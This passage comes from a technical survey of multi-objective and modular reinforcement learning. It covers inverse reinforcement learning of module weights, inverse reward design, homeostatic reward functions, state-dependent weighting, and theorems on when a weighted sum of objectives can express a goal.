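The sum runs over all available actions b, and η determines how reliably the agent picks the best one. Multiplying the probabilities of all the observed actions gives the likelihood of the data, and the best estimate is the set of weights with the highest likelihood. Doubling every weight and halving η would leave all the probabilities unchanged, so behaviour alone cannot determine both η and the overall scale of the weights. Rothkopf and Ballard fix the scale by requiring the weights to add up to one.

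Suppose an observer watches the rabbit choose between north, which is best for food, south, which is safest, and east, which is a compromise. The Q-values are the same as before, and η is 5.

| Weights for food and wolf | North | East | South |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.04 | 0.82 | 0.14 |
| 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.02 |

A step east is likely under both pairs of weights, so seeing one is weak evidence for either. A step north is about 11 times as likely under the second pair as under the first, so seeing one is strong evidence that the rabbit prioritizes food.

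Rothkopf and Ballard then rewrite the likelihood as a product of fractions, one for each module, and fit the weights to that product, which does not equal the original likelihood. With equal weights, the product gives the rabbit's three moves values of 0.01, 0.18 and 0.03. These add up to 0.22 rather than 1, so they cannot be the probabilities of the three moves.

Even so, their method recovered weights well in simulation. The researchers chose the weights with which a virtual walker approached targets, avoided obstacles and followed a walkway, and the method estimated those weights from the walker's movements. The typical error stayed below 0.15 for almost all weights. Estimates became unreliable when the walkway had fewer than about 20 targets or obstacles, because the walker then met too few situations that revealed its priorities. Variable behaviour was less of a problem. A walker with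 weight only on avoiding obstacles wandered off in many directions, but the method could still fit a single set of weights to its different routes.

### Rewards and discount factors together

Zhang and colleagues extended the method to real people. They use the correct likelihood, consider every object in the room instead of only the nearest of each type, and estimate a discount factor for each module as well as a reward. To avoid solving a decision problem for each module, they assume that a person heads straight for an object. The object's value is then

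Q(s, a) = r × γ^d

where r is the module's reward, γ is its discount factor and d is the distance to the object after action a. The reward r does the work of a weight and is negative for obstacles. The value of a direction is the sum of these terms over all objects.

The fit looks for the rewards and discount factors that maximise

Σₜ [ηQ(sₜ, aₜ) − log Σ_b exp(ηQ(sₜ, b))] − λ(|r₁| + … + |rₙ|)

The part in square brackets is the logarithm of the probability of the action observed at time t. The last term is a sparsity penalty, which pushes the rewards of modules that explain little to exactly zero. Zhang and colleagues interpret λ as a limit on how many modules a person can consider at once, since a driver may pass hundreds of objects and attend to only a few. Rothkopf and Ballard had used a similar penalty, but with weights that were non-negative and added up to one. The absolute values of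 such weights always sum to one, so the penalty cannot favour one set of weights over another. Zhang and colleagues don't fix the sum, so their penalty can remove modules.

Fitting the rewards and discount factors together is difficult because the discount factors are raised to powers, and a search can get stuck at a solution that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall. With the discount factors fixed, every γ^d is a known number and each direction's value is a linear function of the rewards. The logarithm of a sum of exponentials of linear functions is convex (its graph never bends downwards), and so is the penalty. The objective subtracts both from a linear term, so its graph never bends upwards and any peak is the highest one. Flipping the sign gives a standard convex minimisation problem. Zhang and colleagues therefore suggest trying a grid of discount factors between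 0 and 1, fitting the rewards for each combination and keeping the best.

### The walking study

The 25 participants wore a headset and walked through a virtual room of 8.5 by 7.3 metres under four sets of instructions: follow the path; follow it and avoid obstacles; follow it and collect targets; or do all three. They received no money. They heard a fanfare when they collected a target and a buzzer when they hit an obstacle, but only if the instructions mentioned that type of object. Each person did four trials with each set of instructions. The researchers fitted the model to three of these trials and used it to predict the fourth, which had a different layout.

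They then put the model in the same positions as the person and measured the angle between the direction it chose and the one the person took. A model that chose directions at random would be off by 90 degrees on average.

| Model | Path only | Path and obstacles | Path and targets | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-modular inverse reinforcement learning | 53.87° | 53.37° | 59.86° | 51.09° |
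| Modular, every discount factor 0.99 | 18.19° | 27.63° | 28.61° | 31.63° |
| Modular, rewards of 1, −1 or 0 set by the instructions | 17.66° | 27.66° | 29.97° | 29.80° |
| Modular, fitted rewards and discount factors | 17.94° | 27.39° | 26.98° | 27.65° |

With all three tasks, the full model's error was little more than half that of the non-modular one. Most of this improvement remained without fitted rewards. The model in the third row fits only the discount factors and gives each module in the instructions a reward of 1, or −1 for obstacles. Its error was just 2.15 degrees larger than the full model's. When people only had to follow the path, this model was slightly more accurate than the full one. The non-modular method had to learn a problem with far more states from about 100 observations per trial, and it used a fixed discount factor.

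The fitted rewards are more informative about people's priorities. Zhang and colleagues took each person's obstacle reward from the second condition and target reward from the third, and averaged their path rewards from the two. They scaled these three rewards so that their sizes added up to one, then compared them with the rewards fitted directly to the fourth condition.

| | Targets | Obstacles | Path |
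|---|---|---|---|
| Combined from the second and third conditions | 0.177 | 0.415 | 0.408 |
| Fitted to the fourth condition | 0.180 | 0.422 | 0.398 |

The differences are well within the standard errors, which range from 0.017 to 0.031. The discount factors matched almost as closely. On average, then, people gave obstacle avoidance about the same weight relative to path following whether or not they were also collecting targets.

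The results fit a simple pattern in which the instructions determine which modules matter, and those modules keep roughly the same relative values. The rewards of modules that the instructions left out varied between conditions, but they didn't always fall to zero, since people walked around obstacles even when told only to follow the path. A single set of weights for all four conditions can't capture this variation, but fitting entirely new weights for each condition would ignore the stability of the relevant modules.

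The evidence for this pattern is limited. It comes from averages over 25 people in one room, who all did the conditions in the same order. The model also assumes that rewards stay constant, so it cannot capture any change in someone's priorities during a trial. The sparsity penalty, which was meant to represent limited attention, had almost no effect, because with only three modules the best value of λ was close to zero.

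### What a designer's weights reveal

Hand-tuned weights are also evidence of what the designer wants, but only in the environments where the designer tested them. In the two-state problem, every first weight between 1/6 and 1/2 gives the same policy, so a designer who wants that policy may stop at 0.2 or at 0.49 and see no difference. If the agent then moves to a new environment where it must choose between returns of (10, 0) and (0, 5), it will choose the second option with a weight of 0.2 and the first with a weight of 0.49.

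Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, turn this observation into a method. In their example, an engineer builds a robot that should reach a target quickly and prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with no lava, so she never thinks about a weight for lava. If the robot takes her reward function literally on a new map with lava, it drives straight through the lava.

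Their method treats the weights w̃ that Alice wrote down as an observation about the weights w* that she really wants. It assumes that she is more likely to write down weights that lead to good behaviour on her training maps:

P(w̃ | w*) ∝ exp(β w*·φ̃)

Here φ̃ lists how often the robot meets each type of terrain on those maps when it follows w̃, and w*·φ̃ is the value Alice would place on that behaviour. The number β measures how good she is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives a probability for each possible w*.

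Alice's maps contain no lava, so the lava count is zero in φ̃ and for every other route she could have seen. True lava weights of −100, 0 and 100 therefore explain her choice equally well. The robot remains uncertain about the lava weight, and if it plans cautiously it goes around lava. In another test, two sensors had always given the same location for the target, and the reward function used only one of them. When their readings differed on a new map, the robot headed for a target that both sensors detected.

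The exact calculation is impractical because it requires computing what the robot would do under every reward function Alice might have written. One of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' approximations uses inverse reinforcement learning. The robot computes how it would behave on the training maps under Alice's weights, treats that behaviour as β demonstrations by an expert, and infers the weights from them.

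Ratner and colleagues proposed in 2018 that designers tune the weights separately for each environment and treat each result as a separate observation, so they don't have to find a single set that works everywhere. Suppose a designer settles on a first weight of 0.2 in the two-state problem and 0.9 in the new environment, where the first option is the right one. The first result shows only that the weight lies between 1/6 and 1/2, and the second only that it is above 1/3, so any weight between 1/3 and 1/2 works in both. Averaging the two weights gives 0.55, which produces the wrong policy in the two-state problem.

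### When the sources disagree

Sometimes no set of weights fits all the evidence. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, give the example of a woman who says she wants avocado toast but nearly always chooses cake. She may have said so to impress her friends, or she may want to eat healthily but give in to temptation. Either way, at least one of the two sources, her statement or her choices, is misleading. Multiplying their likelihoods, the usual way to combine evidence, works badly here because every candidate reward makes one or the other very unlikely.

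Adding the two reward functions gives a definite answer, which can be a problem. In another example from Krasheninnikov and colleagues, an assistant has to book one of four flights, which cost $1 for 9 hours, $2 for 5 hours, $6 for 2 hours and $9 for 1 hour. Alice has asked for the shortest flight, which the assistant represents as a penalty of 1 per dollar and 9 per hour. Her past bookings favour the cheapest, with penalties of 9 per dollar and 1 per hour. The sum penalises dollars and hours equally and selects the $2 flight, which neither source recommended. That flight might be the right compromise, but the assistant can't be certain. Krasheninnikov and colleagues want it to keep all four flights as options and ask Alice.

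Multitask Inverse Reward Design mixes behaviours instead of weights. It simulates an agent for each of two reward functions, combines their trajectories in a random proportion, and uses inverse reinforcement learning to find one reward function that explains the mixture. Repeating this with different proportions gives a range of possible rewards.

The method guarantees that, for every reward function in the range, the resulting behaviour has average outcomes on the straight line between those of the two original agents. If the true reward is a weighted sum of the outcomes, its value along that line is lowest at one of the ends, so the behaviour is never worse than that of the worse original agent.

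This protects only against the worst case. Choosing the shortest and cheapest flights equally often costs $5 and takes 5 hours on average, while the second flight also takes 5 hours but costs $2. Krasheninnikov and colleagues acknowledge that their method can miss such intermediate trade-offs when the sources disagree about more than one feature.

The right method also depends on how the sources might be wrong. In a simulated kitchen, an agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast. One source gives cake a reward of 3 and toast 0, the other gives toast 3 and cake 0, and both give pasta 1. If each source is right about some dish, the agent should make dough and then wait, because neither source ranks pasta highest. But if both rewards of 3 could be mistakes, pasta might be the best dish, and the agent should save the flour. No way of combining the two reward functions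 can be right under both assumptions. The agent makes the dough under the main method but keeps the flour under a variant that allows for errors in each reward separately.

### What comparisons can identify

People often find it easier to compare two outcomes than to write down weights. In the standard Bradley–Terry model, the probability that someone prefers one outcome rises with the difference in utility between them. If the modules' rewards are already known, sufficiently varied comparisons can identify the weights. But if, in every comparison, the option with one more meal also has exactly two more encounters with the wolf, the answers depend only on the value of a meal minus twice the penalty for an encounter, and many pairs of weights fit them equally well.

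The problem is harder if the modules' rewards must also be learned from the comparisons. In *On Generalizing Preference-based Reinforcement Learning to Multi-Objective Problems*, Drago, Mussi and colleagues (2026) let people give one of four answers: the first option is better, the second is better, they are equally good, or they are incomparable because each is better in some respect. Researchers commonly discard the incomparable pairs, although these show where the objectives conflict.

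In their model, each option has a separate utility for each objective. The probability of a clear preference depends on the sum of the differences in utility, and the probability of "incomparable" rises with how widely these differences are spread around their average. Drago and colleagues prove that even unlimited comparisons of sufficient variety identify only part of this structure:

- The sum of the utilities is identified for every option.
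- With two objectives, the separate utilities are identified except for which objective is which and how strongly they conflict. A sharp conflict judged by someone who rarely answers "incomparable" looks the same as a mild conflict judged by someone who often does.
- With three or more objectives, infinitely many different sets of utilities fit the answers equally well.

For example, suppose one option beats another by (3, 0, 0) on three objectives. These differences sum to 3, and their deviations from the average are 2, −1 and −1. If the differences are instead (−1, 2, 2), the sum is still 3, and the deviations are −2, 1 and 1, which have the same spread. The model therefore predicts the same answers in both cases, even though the option is better on one objective and no worse on the others in the first case, but worse on one and better on two in the second. Applying the same change to every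 pair of options gives a different set of objectives that fits all the data.

An agent trained on the recovered objectives can still find the best policy for their equally weighted sum, because that sum is identified. With two objectives, any weighting of the recovered objectives gives a policy that is best for some weighting of the true ones. With three, weights that are far from equal can give a policy that isn't best for any weighting of the true objectives, so a user who moves a slider to "safety first" might be changing a mixture of safety and something else.

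These limits apply to overall judgements, such as people's choices between whole chatbot answers. Some methods avoid the ambiguity by asking about each objective separately, for example which of two routes is safer and which is faster. Those separate judgements can identify the objectives, but they don't show how much speed a person would give up for safety. Finding the weights still requires comparisons in which safety and speed conflict.

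## Why fixed weights fail when priorities depend on the situation

A robot can either work or charge its battery at each step. Its work module gives a reward of 4 for working and 0 for charging, and its charging module gives 0 for working and 2 for charging. Working therefore earns (4, 0) and charging earns (0, 2). With a weight of w on the work module and 1 − w on the charging module, working scores 4w and charging scores 2(1 − w). The robot works if

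4w > 2(1 − w), which simplifies to w > 1/3.

With fixed weights, the robot works if the weight on work is above 1/3 and charges if it is below 1/3, regardless of battery level. At a weight of 0.5, it keeps working until its battery is empty, and at 0.2, it charges even when its battery is full. To work when the battery is full and charge when it is low, the robot would need a weight above 1/3 in one state and below 1/3 in the other, so no constant weight produces this behaviour. At exactly 1/3, the two actions tie in both states, so the weight doesn't determine which one the robot takes.

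Here, every action has weights that select it, but the right weights differ between the two states. The mine example in an earlier section was different because no weights selected the mixed site.

The proof assumes that the robot compares only immediate rewards and that the modules' rewards don't depend on the battery. Dropping either assumption can change the result.

### Fixed weights and fixed influence

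A module with a constant weight can have a large influence in one state and almost none in another. Suppose food worth 1 and a wolf worth −1 are both east of a rabbit, and each module has a weight of 0.5. An object's value is its reward multiplied by 0.9 for every step of distance. If the food is five steps away, the food module's value for stepping east is 0.12 higher than its value for stepping west. If the wolf is ten steps away, the wolf module's value for stepping east is 0.07 lower than its value for stepping west, so the rabbit goes east. If the wolf is two steps away, that difference grows to 0.17 and the rabbit goes west.

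The weights stay at 0.5 throughout. They determine how close the wolf must be before the rabbit turns back. With equal weights, the rabbit turns back when the wolf is nearer than the food. With weights of 0.2 for food and 0.8 for the wolf, it turns back even if the wolf is up to 13 steps further away than the food.

Planning ahead has a similar effect on the robot. Suppose working drains a full battery to low, and charging always fills it. Working on a low battery earns the usual reward of 4 but leaves the robot stranded and unable to earn any more. The discount factor is 0.9, and the work module has all the weight, so charging earns nothing.

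On a low battery, working is worth 4. If the robot charges instead, it can then alternate between working and charging, which is worth

0.9 × (4 + 0.81 × 4 + 0.81² × 4 + …) = 0.9 × 4/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 18.9.

The robot therefore charges, although its charging module has no weight. The same calculation for other weights gives the following behaviour.

| Robot | Weight on work below 1/3 | Weight on work above 1/3 |
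|---|---|---|
| Compares immediate rewards | Always charges | Always works |
| Plans ahead, discount factor 0.9 | Always charges | Works when full, charges when low |

Any constant weight above 1/3 now gives the behaviour that was impossible before, provided the discount factor is high enough. With all the weight on work, the robot charges only if the discount factor is above about 0.62.

There is a general test for whether constant weights can produce a policy π. Let Qᵢ^π be module i's Q-values when the agent follows π. The policy is optimal for the weighted reward exactly when, in every state s and for every alternative action b,

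Σ wᵢ[Qᵢ^π(s, π(s)) − Qᵢ^π(s, b)] ≥ 0.

With two modules, each of these conditions limits w to a range, and the policy is possible if some value of w lies in all the ranges. For the robot that compares immediate rewards, w must be at least 1/3 when the battery is full and at most 1/3 when it is low, so the only possible value is 1/3, where the actions tie. For the robot that plans ahead, any weight works when the battery is low.

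This only works if the work module receives the battery level as an input. Otherwise its values are averages over full and low batteries, and they no longer favor charging at the right time.

### Changing the rewards instead of the weights

A designer can also rewrite the charging module so that, for example, it gives a reward of 8 for charging a low battery and 0 for charging a full one. With a full battery, the robot then works if the weight on work is above 0. With a low battery, it charges if that weight is below 2/3. Every weight between 0 and 2/3 therefore gives the right behaviour, even if the robot doesn't plan ahead.

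This repair requires changing the module, but Simpkins and Isbell wanted programmers to reuse one another's modules unchanged. The designer may then be able to adjust only the weights.

Suppose the designer keeps the modules unchanged but sets the weight on work to 0.5 when the battery is full and 0.2 when it is low.

| Battery | Weight on work | Combined reward for working | Combined reward for charging |
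|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| Low | 0.2 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The last two columns are an ordinary reward function. In general, if the weights depend only on the current state, then

R(s, a) = w(s)R₁(s, a) + (1 − w(s))R₂(s, a)

is one number for each state and action, so it is a single Markov reward. A designer could give it to one module with a constant weight of 1, and the agent would behave in the same way.

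Any policy that chooses its action from the current state is optimal under a reward of 1 for the action it chooses and 0 for every other action. Fixed weights can therefore produce any such policy if the designer may choose the modules freely. But this is little help in practice, because the designer must already know the right action in every state to write that reward.

The equivalence applies to weights on rewards. If the agent multiplies the modules' Q-values by weights for the current state, it applies those weights to all future rewards too. A robot with a low battery would then give its future work a weight of 0.2, even the work it will do on a full battery. The equivalence also requires the state to include everything the weights depend on, which can include earlier rewards. *Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning With Augmented States Requires Rewards After Deployment* (2026) gives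 an example of this.

### A robot that has to balance

Huang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *State-Dependent Objective Coordination for End-to-End Balance and Navigation*, trained a two-wheeled robot that falls over unless it keeps correcting its balance. It must use the same two wheels to reach a goal and avoid obstacles. The reward adds a balance term, a navigation term and a separate safety term. The weight on balance is the robot's tilt divided by 90 degrees, so it is 0 when the robot is upright and 0.1 at a tilt of 9 degrees. The weight on navigation is 1 minus the balance weight.

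With this rule, the simulated robot reached its goal in 98 per cent of runs on a fixed map and 95 per cent on the hardest random maps. None of the fixed weights that Huang and colleagues tested achieved both objectives, because the robot either stood still until time ran out or fell over. In another version, all the weight began on balance and was reduced in stages during training, regardless of the robot's current tilt. That robot ran out of time on both kinds of map.

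With fixed weights, the learning algorithm didn't find a policy that both kept the robot balanced and got it to the goal, even though the training setup included two incentives to balance. A fall ended the run and with it any chance of reaching the goal, and the balance reward included a penalty that grew with the square of the tilt. In theory, planning ahead and a state-dependent reward can both make up for constant weights.

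The experiment also shows how a state-dependent weighting becomes a single reward. The program uses the tilt-based weight only to calculate rewards during training. The finished robot runs one neural network that turns sensor readings into wheel torques, with no separate modules or weighting between them. It reached the goal in 95 per cent of trials on real hardware. Thinking in terms of two objectives and a changing weight helped here in writing a good reward function.

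### Fruit and batteries

In *Emotional Preferences as Goal-Priority Regulation*, Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026) used a task much like the choice between work and charging. An agent on a 3-by-3 grid starts with 6 units of energy and uses one for each action. A tree holds up to four fruits, each worth 5 points of achievement, and a box holds up to three batteries, which restore the agent's energy. If the agent runs out of energy, it loses 10 points of achievement and the game ends. The agent can also end the game by asking for help.

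The researchers trained a controller that can act on any pair of weights for achievement and energy. They then compared several ways of choosing the weights, along with a separate agent rewarded only for surviving.

| How the agent sets its priorities | Average steps survived | Average fruits collected |
|---|---|---|
| Best fixed weights for survival: 0.5 and 0.5 | 12.88 | 1.75 |
| Hand-written rule: energy first at 3 units or fewer | 11.81 | 1.47 |
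| Hand-written rule: energy first while any battery remains | 14.53 | 1.24 |
| Weights learned from the state | 14.97 | 1.37 |
| Single reward for survival | 16.00 | 0.09 |

Letting the weights vary helps only if they depend on the right feature of the situation. The rule that put energy first when energy was low did worse than the best fixed weights. It may have reacted too late, since opposite corners of the grid are four moves apart. The other rule, which depended on whether any batteries were left, did almost as well as the learned weights. The learned weights followed a similar pattern, with no battery remaining in 93 per cent of the cases where they put nearly everything on achievement.

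The comparison with fixed weights is less clear than it appears from the numbers, because only the agent with learned weights and the single-reward agent were trained on survival itself. The agents with fixed weights pursued fruit and energy, and they ended almost every game by asking for help. The single-reward agent survived longest, as expected if one well-chosen reward can replace changing weights, but it collected almost no fruit.

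### When the failure is serious

Whether fixed weights fail always depends on the set of modules. The work-or-charge example shows that they fail for two particular modules and an agent that doesn't plan ahead. With other modules or longer planning, fixed weights can be enough. But the fixes all depend on the battery level, so they fail when the agent or its designer doesn't know it.

If the robot has no battery gauge, it cannot distinguish a full battery from a low one, so neither a new reward nor a state-dependent weight can make it respond to the difference. It needs a sensor, or a memory of how long it has worked since it last charged.

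The designer may also not have foreseen that the battery matters, in which case they will write neither a charging reward that depends on it nor a rule for changing the weights. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' robot drove through lava because its designer had similarly not foreseen lava.

Finally, the robot may face a situation that never came up in training. Suppose staff charged it every night while it was learning, so it never had a low battery. Its Q-values contain no information about being stranded, so it has no learned reason to charge. A robot with a single set of Q-values would need new experience to correct this. If the robot has separate Q-values for work and charging, someone can raise the weight on charging at once.

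### Reward as the reduction of a need

Animals face these problems with food, water, salt and temperature. Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, proposed a reward function that makes priorities follow the state of the body. Homeostasis is the process by which a body keeps quantities such as blood sugar close to a target value, known as the set point. If hᵢ is the current level of quantity i and hᵢ* is its set point, the animal's overall "drive" is its distance from the set points:

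D = (|h₁* − h₁|ⁿ + |h₂* − h₂|ⁿ + …)^(1/m)

The constants n and m determine how strongly large deficits count. The reward for an action is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

r = D(before) − D(after)

Suppose n = 4, m = 2, and an animal's only need is food. If its deficit is 4 units, a one-unit meal reduces the drive from 16 to 9, for a reward of 7. If its deficit is 1 unit, the same meal reduces the drive from 1 to 0, for a reward of 1, so the meal is worth seven times as much to the hungrier animal.

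Other needs reduce the value of food. A one-unit meal is worth 3 to an animal with a food deficit of 2 and no thirst, but only 0.79 if the animal also has a water deficit of 3. Keramati and Gutkin point to similar effects in real animals, such as hunger inhibiting sexual behaviour.

For small changes, this reward is a weighted sum of the changes in each quantity. With dᵢ as the deficit in quantity i, the weight is

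2dᵢ³ / √(d₁⁴ + d₂⁴ + …)

In the last example, the weight is 1.6 for food and 5.5 for water. These weights change with every meal, but the formula that produces them stays the same. If the learner receives the state of both the body and the outside world, the reward is again a single Markov reward. The priorities shift because of the choice of n and m. If both were 1, a unit of food would be worth the same at every level of hunger below the set point.

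Keramati and Gutkin prove that maximising this reward is equivalent to keeping the body close to its set points. With D₀ as the starting drive and Dₜ as the drive after t steps, a version of their argument in discrete steps is

(D₀ − D₁) + γ(D₁ − D₂) + γ²(D₂ − D₃) + … = D₀ − (1 − γ)(D₁ + γD₂ + γ²D₃ + …)

The starting drive is fixed, so the policy with the largest discounted reward also has the smallest discounted total of later drives. This holds only if the discount factor is below 1. Without discounting, the rewards over a finite period add up to the first drive minus the last, so starving for a week and then eating would score the same as eating immediately.

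Such a system can still use constant weights. In *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning*, Yoshida, Arikawa and colleagues (2024) trained a simulated four-legged animal to find two kinds of food, each supplying one nutrient. The animal's deficits determined what it needed at a given moment, while the weights on the two needs affected its long-term foraging pattern.

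### One learner or one for each need

Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues (2022) used this kind of reward to compare a single learner with a modular one in *Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*. Their agent moves around a grid with four resources, each most plentiful in a different place. It has four internal levels, which start at 0.5, have set points of 5 and fall by 0.004 on every step. Standing on a resource raises one level while the others keep falling. Each agent learned over a single run of 30,000 steps.

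The single learner was a deep Q-network whose reward was the reduction in overall drive. The modular agent had four smaller networks, which together had about as many parameters as the single network. Each received the full input but only the reward for its own need. The agent added their Q-values, so the modules had equal, fixed weights.

The agents explored by taking random actions, which either stopped after a single step or tapered off over as many as 10,000 steps. The single learner did better with more exploration, but the modular agent did at least as well as the best single learners even with almost no random moves. Dulberg and colleagues suggest that conflicting needs themselves produce exploration, because a module gathers new experience whenever another module determines where the agent goes.

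Halfway through another test, the fourth level was fixed at 20, a value the agents had never encountered. The modular agent kept its other three levels near their set points, but the single learner's levels drifted away and didn't clearly recover.

The reward formulas may explain part of this difference. A level of 20 is 15 away from its set point, and 15⁴ is 50,625. If the single learner's formula still includes this term, correcting a deficit of 1 in another need reduces the drive from √50,626 to √50,625, which gives a reward of about 0.002. Before the change, the same correction would have given a reward of 1 if the other needs were all satisfied. In the modular agent it still gives 1, because each module's formula contains only its own need. The test therefore changed the single learner's rewards as well as its input. A fairer comparison would have given the single learner the sum of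 the four modules' rewards.

The follow-up study, *Having multiple selves helps learning agents explore and adapt* (2023), tested modular agents in a wider range of environments. They coped better when the environment changed and as the number of needs grew. According to the study's supporting analysis, these advantages came from the modules' built-in exploration and from more efficient representations of the task.

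Neither explanation involves changing weights. The modular agent responds to hunger or thirst because each module receives the internal levels as input and gets more reward for correcting a larger deficit. The experiments are therefore evidence that fixed weights can work when the modules' inputs and rewards reflect the relevant needs. They don't show whether changing the weights would work better, because Dulberg and colleagues compared architectures, not weightings. The researchers suggest an arbitrator that re-weights the needs as future work.

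### Rats that suddenly wanted salt

All of these agents could learn about a deficit by experiencing it. Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, tested what happens when the deficit is new. They trained 12 rats with three levers that slid out of the wall. One lever signalled that a solution about three times as salty as seawater was about to flow into the rat's mouth. Another signalled sugar water, and the third signalled nothing. The rats learned to approach the sugar lever and turn away from the salt lever.

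After at least 50 pairings of each lever with its taste, the researchers injected the rats with drugs that mimic a severe lack of sodium. As *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* explains, laboratory animals almost never experience such a deficiency, so the rats had no chance to learn what salt is worth in that state. The next day, the researchers presented the levers without salt or sugar. The rats approached the salt lever the first time it appeared, sniffed and nibbled it, and pressed it more than ten times as much as on any earlier day. Their response to the other two levers didn't change significantly.

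Several days later, when the rats' sodium levels were back to normal, the salt lever attracted them much less, though they hadn't tasted the strong salt solution again.

An agent that stores a single learned value for each lever can't behave like this. All its experiences with the salt lever were bad, so it would have to taste the salt in its new state before the value could rise. Including sodium in the agent's state isn't enough either, because the agent has no experience of the new state.

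Several other models do fit the result. In Keramati and Gutkin's framework, an agent can learn which outcome to expect and then calculate how much that outcome would reduce its current drive. The incentive-salience model adds to the learned reward a number that depends on the body's state, which can turn a negative value positive. *Reward Bases* accounts for the result by keeping separate values for different kinds of reward and changing their weights with the animal's needs. If the weights can't be negative, this takes at least two modules, such as one for the unpleasant taste and one for sodium, because changing a single module's weight could reduce the rat's aversion to the lever but not turn it into attraction.

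The experiment doesn't show which of these mechanisms rats use. The effect may also depend on a distinctive cue. Robinson and Berridge contrast their result with earlier experiments in which rats had to choose actions by remembering what those actions had produced. Those rats didn't seek out salt until they had tasted it again while short of sodium.

The rats also had the advantage of an inherited link between low sodium and the value of salt, which could evolve because wild animals often run short of sodium. A robot that has never had a low battery responds to one correctly only if its designer has built in a similar link.

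## Goals that no constant weighting can express

Rewriting a module's reward can often repair a failure of fixed weights, as it did for the robot with a low battery. But for some goals, no weighted sum of the objectives ranks the possible policies correctly. The strongest argument for weighted sums is a theorem that the economist John Harsanyi published in 1955, and it also helps identify these goals.

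Harsanyi asked how a group's preferences should depend on those of its members. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, applies the same mathematics to an agent with several objectives. The theorem has two premises. The first is that each objective's preferences, and the agent's overall preferences, obey the four axioms of expected-utility theory. Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022), in *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, explain some of them with an apple, a banana and chocolate:

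- Completeness means that for any two options, you prefer one or find them equally good. Having no view is not allowed.
- Transitivity means that if you prefer an apple to a banana and a banana to chocolate, you prefer an apple to chocolate.
- Independence means that if you prefer an apple to a banana, you also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to one that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails, however the coins are weighted.
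- Continuity means that if a banana ranks between an apple and chocolate, there is some weighted coin between the apple and the chocolate that is exactly as good as the banana.

The second premise is Pareto indifference: if two options are equally good for every objective, they are equally good overall. From these premises, Harsanyi proved that the overall value of any option is a weighted sum of its values for the separate objectives, plus a constant:

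V = c + w₁V₁ + w₂V₂ + … + wₙVₙ

Pitis stresses that the same weights apply in every state and under every policy.

The second premise implies that the overall value depends only on the objectives' values. The first implies that a fair coin toss between two options is worth the average of their values, both for each objective and overall. The rule that computes the overall value from the objectives' values must therefore always turn averages into averages, so it has to be linear.

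The theorem doesn't determine the weights, and they can be negative. Pitis chose the weak second premise so that a group can go against a sociopath's wishes when everyone else is indifferent. Positive weights require a stronger premise, that the group prefers whatever some members prefer and none oppose. The theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events.

A mine owner who wants a balance of minerals would reject the independence premise. In the earlier example, the copper site yields (10, 0) and the zinc site (0, 10). If the owner judges a plan by the smaller of its two average yields, both sites score 0, so they are equally good. Independence then implies that a coin toss between them is equally good too. But the coin toss averages 5 tonnes of each mineral, so it scores 5.

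### Ranking every policy

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, proved a similar theorem for reinforcement learning. They consider any rule that ranks all policies by their returns on several objectives. A single Markov reward can reproduce this ranking in the same decision problem only if some weighted sum of the objectives' rewards can too.

Harsanyi's theorem doesn't cover this case, because it assumes a finite number of outcomes and allows every probability distribution over them. A decision problem can have infinitely many possible histories, and its policies produce only some of the distributions over those histories. Skalse and Abate instead use the discounted visit counts μ(s, a) from an earlier section. Every return, including that of the single reward, is a linear function of these counts. If the single reward's return depends on the counts only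 through the other returns, it must be a linear combination of those returns.

They apply the theorem to four rules:

- Strict priority ranks policies by the first return and uses the second only to break ties.
- The worst-case rule ranks policies by their lowest return.
- Threshold counting ranks policies by how many returns reach a set level.
- A floor requires the first return to reach a set level, and ranks the policies that do so by the second return. It ranks policies below the floor by the first return.

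The mine example shows why no single reward can express the last three goals. Suppose the owner goes to the copper site with probability p and otherwise to the zinc site. Under any single reward, the average return is p times the copper site's return plus (1 − p) times the zinc site's. As p goes from 0 to 1, this average rises steadily, falls steadily or stays the same, so it can't peak in between.

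| Chance of going to the copper site | Average yields | Lowest yield | Number of yields of at least 4 | Rank with a floor of 3 on copper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0, 10) | 0 | 1 | 4th |
| 0.3 | (3, 7) | 3 | 1 | 1st |
| 0.5 | (5, 5) | 5 | 2 | 2nd |
| 1 | (10, 0) | 0 | 1 | 3rd |

All three rules favour a plan in the middle of the table.

With only the copper and zinc sites, a weighted sum can express strict priority for copper. More copper always means less zinc, so two plans never tie on copper while differing in zinc, and zinc can have a weight of 0. This stops working if there is also a mixed site that yields (4, 4). Going to the copper site with probability 0.4 and the zinc site otherwise yields (4, 6), which should rank above (4, 4) because it has the same copper and more zinc, so zinc needs a positive weight. Suppose the weights are 1 for copper and 0.01 for zinc. Going to the mixed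 site 999 times in 1,000 and to the copper site once yields (4.006, 3.996). This plan should rank above (4, 6) because it has more copper, but it scores 4.046 against 4.06. A small enough zinc weight fixes this comparison, but it still misranks a plan that goes to the copper site even less often.

The exceptions to these results are cases where the rule is trivial. For example, a single reward is enough to express the worst-case rule if the same objective has the lowest return under every policy.

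The floor in the table applies only to the average yield, so a safety limit of this kind would allow some very unsafe runs as long as the average was acceptable.

### One good policy or a complete ranking

A designer who wants one particular behaviour needs much less than a complete ranking of policies. Every deterministic policy that depends only on the current state is optimal under some reward, as shown in the previous section. Skalse and Abate acknowledge this but argue that training rarely finds the best policy in a complex task, so the reward also has to rank the imperfect policies that training might produce.

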